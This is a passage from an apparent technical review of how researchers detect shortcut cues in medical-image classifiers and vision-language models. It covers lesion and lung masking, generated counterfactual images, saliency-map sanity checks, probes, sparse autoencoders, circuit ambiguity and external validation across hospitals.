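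The researchers then inpainted the patches in the training images and trained a second classifier. Removing patches from test images now made almost no difference (99.9% against 99.3%). But inserting them still lowered the detection of malignant lesions from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though this classifier had no patches in its training images to associate with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suspect that it responded unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. A large response to an inserted object therefore doesn't prove a shortcut. The removal test on the first classifier is better evidence, because that classifier had seen thousands of images of skin without a patch.

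### X-rays without lungs

An experimenter who doesn't know the confounder can hide the disease instead. If a network still separates sick from healthy patients when the relevant part of the image is blacked out, it must be using something else. Bissoto and colleagues (2019) hid the lesion in skin photographs, and Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays. Hemelings and colleagues (2021) got good results for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, using images without the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

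In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) point out that Bissoto's and Hemelings's teams trained and tested each model on images masked in the same way. This shows that the unmasked part of the image contains predictive information, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and tested each network on all five. The versions showed the whole image, everything except the lungs, everything outside a box around the lungs, only the lungs, or only the area inside the box.

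When the training and test images had the same masking, every network did well. The AUCs for pleural effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, and the AUC for pneumonia was 0.74 even with the whole box hidden. A model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for pleural effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the area outside the lungs contains predictive information beyond those three variables.

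For all five diseases, networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. When the researchers enlarged the black area, performance mostly held up until little of the picture was left. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until the picture was completely black.

Some evidence of disease lies outside the lungs. The heart remains visible, and fluid from an effusion collects around the lungs, partly beyond the mask. A mask that follows the lungs also reveals their shape, so the researchers included the box. To see how much evidence remained, they showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images with hidden lungs contained 35 cases of the five diseases, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart. He is only one reader, but it seems unlikely that the networks' success came mainly from ordinary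 signs of disease.

Masked images also differ from the whole images the networks were trained on. This could explain why these networks did so badly on the lungs alone, where the AUC for some diseases was at or below chance. It doesn't easily explain why they did well when the lungs were hidden, because the researchers masked images of sick and healthy patients in the same way, and unfamiliarity alone wouldn't make the networks rank the sick patients higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a shortcut in the chest X-rays, though it doesn't identify the cue.

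At first, the glaucoma networks seemed to depend on the optic disc, the relevant part of the eye. In 1,345 photographs from three types of camera, networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a box covered it. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for whole images.

A network can rely on the right region of an image and still use a shortcut. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on discs alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only. The AUC rose to 1.0, so the network responds strongly to the size of that area. In the training images the visible area matches the disc, so the network may have learned that large discs go with glaucoma. The whole photographs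 used to train the other network had no black border around the disc, so we don't know whether that network uses disc size too.

Separating cues within a region requires edits that change one property and leave the region visible. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, blur the lungs to weaken texture, shuffle 16 tiles to disrupt shape, and halve the brightness. They train the network so that all three edits lower its score by similar amounts. But there is no obvious way to compare the size of a blur with the size of a loss of brightness, and a disease may be more visible in texture than in shape.

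### Answering questions about a missing X-ray

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, so they can also use the question's wording as a shortcut. The simplest test is to remove the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 multiple-choice questions from an Italian medical examination, chosen because they require the image, and replaced each image with a blank one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that this replacement lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o by more than 25% and that of three other models by less than 10%.

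Training may lead models to rely less on the image. Earlier work found that training on written medical questions alone can match or beat training with images, even on benchmarks that include images. Building on that finding, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether text-only training raises scores while weakening the models' reliance on the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the models that also received the X-ray (47.9% and 46.6%). On a set of questions where the finding was always present, the language model scored 91.8%, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

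*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes to split a model's accuracy into a part that comes from the image and a part from the text, by comparing real images with blank, scrambled, missing and similar but wrong ones. But how much accuracy a model loses when the image changes also depends on its default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, three models that normally use the image answered "no" whenever they answered at all, so the only correct answers these models kept were those that had already been "no". Another model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, kept 87.1% of its correct answers, largely because it had rarely answered "yes" with the real X-rays.

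The researchers therefore replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had either the opposite label for the finding or the same label. The same-label swap is the control, since it changes the patient but not the correct answer. In a separate test, they blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding or, as a control, a region of the same size in a comparable position. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that changed. It omits the region test for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which had only 25 correct answers in that test.

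| System | Opposite label | Same label | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 59.5 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it flipped, so its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. The other four systems use the image.

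Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that these four kept about half of their correct answers when the label flipped. A system can repeat its old answer because it misread the new X-ray, not only because it ignored the image. The image-only classifier must have misread many of the new X-rays, since it kept 40.5% of its correct answers without ever receiving a question. The other three may have done the same.

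A swap also changes every confounder that goes with the disease, so it can't separate disease evidence from a shortcut. If sicker patients more often have their X-rays taken from front to back, the predictions of a model that detects only beam direction will also vary with the label. For the four systems that use the image, the gap between the first two columns ranged from 23 to 42 percentage points, and from 16 to 34 on the questions where both replacement X-rays had the same beam direction as the original. Part of the response may therefore come from beam direction, although these questions may also differ in other ways.

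The image-only classifier responded most to the label and least to the marked region. It may use a confounder elsewhere in the image, but the result could also have harmless explanations. Some diseases appear in several places, and the radiologist marked more than one region in 176 of the 452 cases, but the researchers hid only one. The classifier's score may also have fallen without crossing the threshold between "yes" and "no", which a measure based on changed answers would miss.

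### Adding a disease to a healthy chest

A more precise edit would add one disease to an X-ray and leave the patient, the scanner and the hospital unchanged. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this from two existing image generators. The tool adds random noise to a real X-ray, then removes it step by step, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The amount of noise determines how much the result can differ from the original.

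Two radiologists who didn't know the prompts judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. It was present in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both. When the researchers mixed edited images with real ones, the radiologists judged 97% of the edited images realistic.

Cooke and colleagues then added each of the six diseases to X-rays with no recorded abnormality and ran four existing models on the edited images. They converted each score to a percentile among the model's scores for the whole dataset, because the models use their scales differently. In all four models, adding one disease also changed the scores for the others. In Ark+, the model with the weakest shortcuts overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. The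 researchers conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for many illnesses.

However, the generator has its own confounders. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense, but also in 35% to 50% of those with other added diseases. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart after a mass is added may therefore be right. Cooke and colleagues compared the predictions with how often the radiologists had seen each combination, which helps with this problem.

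Cooke and colleagues did not compare the edited images with copies that had gone through the generator without gaining a disease, a control equivalent to Nauta's randomly inpainted skin. Without it, we can't rule out that faint traces of the generator raised some scores. They acknowledge that an edit may contain subtle changes that people can't see, and a radiologist's approval doesn't rule these out.

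The researchers also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH images. The last two columns are for PadChest, a Spanish dataset that neither model was trained on.

| Disease | NIH, real only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
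| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Most of the gains were smaller in the Spanish data, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. The new model also had far more training images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts.

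In a repeat of the stress test, the new model responded much less to the wrong diseases. The same generator produced both the training images and the test images, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Each edit had added exactly one disease, and the model now tended to score one disease too low when another was present. This might harm patients who have two diseases at once.

### Letting a generator propose the cue

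RoentMod users have to specify the change they want to make to an image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead trained generators to find changes that flip a classifier's output, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), published in a journal later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps.

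For an original image $x$ and a target prediction $t$, the generator produces a counterfactual image $x'$. In outline, its training reduces the sum of three penalties:

$$d(x',x)+r(x')+\big|f(x')-t\big|$$

The first grows as $x'$ departs from the original, the second as $x'$ looks less like a real photograph, and the third as the classifier's output $f(x')$ moves away from the target. The researchers also modified an earlier version of the method so that the generator would change only what affects the classifier.

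For each original, the generator made one image that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two with each other, instead of with the original, guards against traces of the generator that appear in both. The RoentMod test lacked this kind of control.

Two dermatologists screened out images with visible flaws. Then each independently reviewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. They recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed. Across thousands of images, their notes showed which attributes tended to change with each classifier's prediction, and in which direction.

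All five classifiers used some of the same signs as dermatologists. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference and usually went with a malignant prediction. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion or to an irregular network of pigment.

Other differences were in the surrounding skin. Hair mostly went with benign predictions in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Visible skin grooves went with benign predictions in two classifiers. A pinker background appeared in up to 42% of the pairs, depending on the classifier. It made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the pinkness to lighting or the camera's colour balance, so it is probably a shortcut.

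Because the two images in a pair often differed in several ways, any one difference might have been a side effect of another. The researchers checked pinkness separately by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a simple program. The predictions moved in the directions the generated pairs had suggested, by up to 0.17 on average. The researchers could not check most other attributes because no reliable tool can, for example, add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

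Darker background skin consistently went with malignant predictions, most often in a classifier trained only on light skin. The darkening could represent a darker-skinned patient or a badly lit photograph, and the generated images don't separate the two. This matters because a classifier that raises its score for every dark-skinned patient would need a different remedy from one affected by shadows.

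The number of pairs in which an attribute differs depends on how strongly the classifier relies on that attribute, but also on how common it is in the photographs, how easily the generator can change it and how readily a dermatologist notices it. So the list may leave out a cue that the classifier uses.

Newer generators produce more convincing images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones, and *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies the approach to microscope images of cancer. Realism makes the images easier to interpret but doesn't help with cues that people can't see, such as the difference between 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla scans. A generator could flip a classifier's prediction by changing only the scanner noise, and the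 two images would look the same to doctors. A changed prediction with no visible change in the image would at least be a warning.

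## Looking inside the network: saliency maps, probes and learned features

An image edit can test a cue only after a person or a generator has proposed it. Researchers therefore also look inside the network for hidden factors that might point to cues nobody has thought of. The most common tool is the saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a method attributes the prediction.

### From gradients to heat maps

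The simplest saliency map gives each pixel $i$ the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$, where $S(x)$ is a score such as the network's output for pneumonia before conversion to a probability. The gradient is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score rises with the brightness $b$ of the metal token and then levels off, so that $S=\min(b,1)$, and the token in this image has a brightness of 2. The gradient is zero, although removing the token would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. With a baseline brightness of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the token gets $2\times0.5=1$, its full effect. With a baseline of 1, it gets 0. The map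 therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which the network doesn't determine.

Grad-CAM, which is widely used in medical imaging, works with hidden factors instead of pixels. Image networks arrange many of their hidden units in grids called feature maps, in which every unit responds to the same pattern at a different position. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in the last such layer, Grad-CAM computes

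$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad M_{uv}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The first step measures how strongly the score depends on each pattern, averaged over the $Z$ positions in the grid. The second adds up the patterns at each position and replaces negative totals with zero. In DenseNet-121, the grid is only 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224-pixel image, so the program must enlarge a coarse map to cover the X-ray.

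The sum over $k$ also hides which pattern was responsible. Suppose that one feature map detects the edge of a collapsed lung, another detects a drainage tube, and both have the value 2 at the same position. A network with weights of 1 and 0 on these maps and a network with weights of 0 and 1 both produce a heat of 2 there. Both heat maps are correct, and a radiologist might approve of both networks after seeing them, although one relies only on the tube. The glaucoma network that responded to the size of the visible disc would also pass this inspection.

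### A source tag on pictures of horses

Saliency maps have nevertheless exposed shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, gives each pixel a share of the model's output, and the shares add up to that output.

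Both models recognised horses well. The network's map marked the horse and rider, but the older model's map mostly marked a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

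The neural network had a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they inspected the maps by hand. They found it with a program that sorts the maps for one class into clusters. In one cluster of aeroplane pictures, the maps marked the padding, the strips added at the borders to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

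This is good evidence that maps can reveal a cue nobody was looking for. But these maps looked wrong because they highlighted places where no horse or aeroplane should be. Scanner noise covers the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a map could look right even if the model relied on that noise. Confirming that the model used the cue also required an edit in both the horse and aeroplane cases.

### Maps that survive random weights

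A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Then they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. A map that helps find a network's mistakes should change in both tests.

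Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the ReLU units, produced practically the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that both methods had done well on other measures of map quality.

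In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, and noise multiplied by a picture of a bird still looks like a bird. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. If a photograph contains only one prominent object, a method may mark that object whatever the weights are. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that object, and its map for a random network looked clearly different. So failing the test doesn't always mean that a method is faulty. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but the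 map may still mark a cue the network doesn't use.

Another way to test the maps is to compare them with a radiologist's outlines, as Saporta and colleagues did for seven methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM generally located the diseases best, but all seven methods did worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of that benchmark on small findings and complicated shapes. The cause is unclear, because a map that misses the disease may misrepresent what the network uses, or may correctly show that the network uses something else.

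### Planted tags, known and unknown

To separate these two explanations, researchers need networks whose cues they know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such networks by planting a cue in one class of the training images. They used hand X-rays (for judging bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

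To check each model, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared saliency maps using an index of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

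| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound model, tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against sound model, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

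All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also did so, somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). A bright spot over a side marker is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the marker.

The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user could not detect the problem from the maps. With guided backpropagation, this is because the two models' maps were very similar. With the other methods the maps differed, but a user with only one model has no second map for comparison, and retraining a sound model might also change its map. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even when the user knew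 the cue.

The researchers also tested a method called TCAV, which requires example images of a concept the user chooses. It finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates these examples from other images, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps but missed the blur. When the researchers included only medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable.

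A third method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the model was faulty and the test image was tagged, more tagged images appeared at the top of the ranking. The user therefore has to know which test image to choose.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

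| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4, so they doubted it but did not reject it. Seeing influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV results rejected the faulty model. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would also need to know which concept to test.

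*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain statistical traces of a shortcut but people don't notice those traces. But building a detector for them requires examples of faulty and sound models, and a detector built on hospital tags may not work for scanner noise.

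### Training a network to produce a better map

Some researchers now use the maps to correct the network. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to sort chest X-rays into four classes (COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and normal). A second network learned to tell the classifier's heat maps from outlines of the lungs, while the classifier learned to produce maps that the second network couldn't tell from the outlines. They report that the maps concentrated more on the lungs and that the classifier became more robust.

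A classifier whose map is confined to the lungs may still use other parts of the image. The training adjusts only the map for the correct class, and that map omits negative evidence. Suppose a token in the corner lowers the scores for the other three classes. The probability of the correct class then rises, because the four probabilities add up to 1, but the map shows nothing over the token. Each position in the last layer can also receive information from a wide area of the image, so a hot spot over the lung may depend partly on pixels outside it.

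### A probe for the patient's sex

Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's hidden factors. If a probe can predict the sex of new patients, the hidden layer encodes sex, but the diagnosis may hardly depend on it, as in the rebalanced effusion models.

For example, suppose a network has the hidden factors $h_1=c+s$ and $h_2=s$, where $c$ is the cloudiness of the lung and $s$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Its output is $h_1-h_2$. A probe can read the patient's sex from $h_2$ without error, but $s$ cancels out of the output, so the diagnosis depends only on $c$.

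To check this, one has to change sex in all the hidden factors at once, as a change in the image would. Going from a man to a woman with equally cloudy lungs changes the hidden factors by $(-1,-1)$ and the output by $-1+1=0$. Disabling only $h_2$ gives the wrong answer, because setting it to 0 removes one of two traces of sex that normally cancel, which raises the output by 1 for every man. In general, if a cue shifts the hidden factors by $v$ and the readout weights are $w$, a linear readout uses the cue exactly when $w^Tv\neq0$.

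Researchers can estimate $v$ by subtracting the average hidden factors of women from those of men. The two groups must otherwise be alike. If more of the men are sick, the difference also contains disease evidence, and shifting the hidden factors along it changes the diagnosis even if the network ignores sex. In a non-linear network, the same shift can change one patient's diagnosis but not another's, so researchers need to test it on many patients.

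A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either. Suppose two hidden factors are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they match in images of men and differ in images of women. Neither factor alone predicts sex, and a linear probe does no better than chance. A later layer could still recover the patient's sex by comparing the two factors.

### Splitting hidden factors into features

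Probes and TCAV both require researchers to name the property they are looking for, and few researchers take that step. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts or report such tests.

A sparse autoencoder can supply a list of candidates. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the hidden factors $z$ of the first from a small number of active features:

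$$a=\mathrm{TopK}(W_ez+b),\qquad \hat z=W_da+c$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$. There are usually many more features than hidden factors, but each input can activate only a few features, so it is often efficient to give a recurring pattern, such as a tube, its own feature. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those images have in common.

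The formula does not require a feature to correspond to one thing in the image. The researchers also choose how many features to learn and how many can be active, so a drain may be represented by one feature or by several for its different positions.

### Rating X-ray features with a language model

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) used a language model to name the features. They studied the familiar case of pneumothorax and the chest drain, using 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, half with both and half with neither. RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, converted each image into 768 hidden factors. The researchers trained a linear readout on these factors without changing RAD-DINO.

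The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. After ordinary training, the readout's worst-group accuracy was only 33.3%, so it had learned to use the drain or something that accompanies it. The same readout trained on balanced data reached 56.0%.

Next, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and kept the 120 features most strongly associated with the pneumothorax label. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted but no drain labels. In one prompt, they told Claude that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain or similar line. In the other, they asked how spurious the feature was, without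 mentioning drains.

The researchers kept features rated at least 8, which left 24 for the first prompt and 38 for the second. The second list contained drains but also ECG leads, image borders, and text and side markers printed on the X-ray.

They used these features to sort images by how strongly the suspected cues appeared, then used the difference between group averages to estimate how the cues shift RAD-DINO's hidden factors. They chose this method because, as in the example of patient sex, the direction that best detects a cue can differ from the direction in which the cue shifts the hidden factors. They then retrained the readout with a penalty for using the estimated directions. When the penalty covered several directions, some versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% reached with balanced data.

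The method depended on drain labels more than the ratings did. The 600 images used to estimate the directions included equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The researchers also chose the number of directions and other settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients with drain labels. A hospital that didn't know about the drain couldn't balance the images or choose the settings this way.

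The improvement is uncertain. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so it is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Matching the balanced readout is therefore an undemanding test.

The ratings also varied with the prompt. Six of the 24 features that scored above the cut-off for tubes fell below it when the prompt was about spurious cues in general. Either the general prompt missed some tubes or the tube-specific prompt produced false positives, and only an independent check of the features could show which.

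The drain also may not have been an unknown cue. The general prompt listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples, and the drain is a well-known shortcut that may have appeared in the language model's training data. Scanner noise would be a harder test, because the highlighted areas might have nothing visible in common.

### Several circuits for one network

A more ambitious approach is to explain how a network computes its answer. Researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on a task, and for the algorithm that the circuit carries out, though there may be more than one of each.

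Suppose a network has one unit for cloudy lungs and another for the token, and predicts pneumonia if either is active. In the training hospitals, every pneumonia patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. Disabling the token unit changes none of the predictions on these images, so the lung unit qualifies as a circuit. Disabling the lung unit changes none of them either, so the token unit also qualifies. One researcher could report that the network reads disease and another that it reads the token, with equally good evidence. An image with a token and clear lungs would show that the lung unit doesn't explain the whole network.

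A single circuit can also have several descriptions. Suppose a network determines whether exactly one lung is cloudy. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for a cloudy lung and 0 for a clear one, it can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

and answer "yes" if the result is positive. On one description, the first unit counts the cloudy lungs and the second corrects the count when both are cloudy. On another, the first unit detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the answer is "yes" when only the first is active. Swapping the units' values between images doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same yes-or-no answer after every swap.

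Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this ambiguity affects both main ways of explaining a network, according to Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. In either case, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The internal recordings in He and colleagues' example don't remove this problem, because they only help to choose between known candidates.

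### When two explanations count as one

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. An engineer can work with either description of the cloudy-lung network, since both correctly predict what it will do. This reply doesn't help with the lung and token circuits, which predict different answers for a healthy patient with a token.

Another reply is that some rival explanations are the same one in different words. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. The two descriptions of the cloudy-lung network fail this test. A network whose first unit is 1 for either one or two cloudy lungs fits the second description but not the first, because it doesn't count the cloudy lungs.

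Sun and Toneva also developed a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task. Then they check whether hidden factors are more similar between variants of the same network than between variants of different networks. If the two networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be the more similar pair about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If they are always the more similar pair, the score is 0.

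They tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs as networks, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

They also compared language models on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, compared with 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

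The test still requires researchers to know which components don't affect the task, so they must already have identified at least part of a circuit. A high score for two pneumonia networks would suggest that they work in the same way, but both could be using the token.

An explanation of a network doesn't have to be unique to show whether the network uses the token. The network's mapping determines its output when the token changes and the rest of the image stays the same, so every explanation that is correct for all images must predict the same result. Explanations checked only on images where the token and the disease occur together can still predict different results.

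## Tests in other hospitals and in clinical trials

Two explanations of a network can predict the same outputs for every image from one hospital but different outputs for images from another. External validation, a test on patients from other hospitals, uses this difference and doesn't require looking inside the network. If the model relies on a metal token that the new hospital doesn't use, its score should fall. But the score can also fall for other reasons, and some shortcuts don't lower it.

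### Why a score falls

The new patients may be harder to diagnose. Suppose a model uses only disease evidence, and its AUC is 0.95 for severe pneumonia and 0.75 for mild pneumonia. Its overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of cases of each, so it is 0.91 at a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe and 0.79 at one where 20% are severe.

Labels may also mean different things at different hospitals. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while people labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand. If a fifth of a hospital's positive labels belong to patients without pneumonia, even a perfect model has an AUC of only 0.9 there, because it can only guess when comparing a wrongly labelled patient with a healthy one.

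Poor images can hide signs of disease. A Google programme to detect diabetic retinopathy in Thailand failed partly because the software couldn't handle low-quality photographs (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, 2026).

These differences can also raise a score. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on carelessly labelled images may score higher on an outside collection in which a doctor has picked clear examples. That gain could hide the drop caused by a shortcut that no longer works.

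### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each at all three hospital systems. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

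The last network was no worse at ranking patients in Indiana than within either of its two training hospitals. Its AUC was 0.815 in Indiana and 0.931 on the pooled patients of the training hospitals, but easy comparisons between patients from different hospitals had raised the pooled score, so the gap doesn't show that the network failed to generalise.

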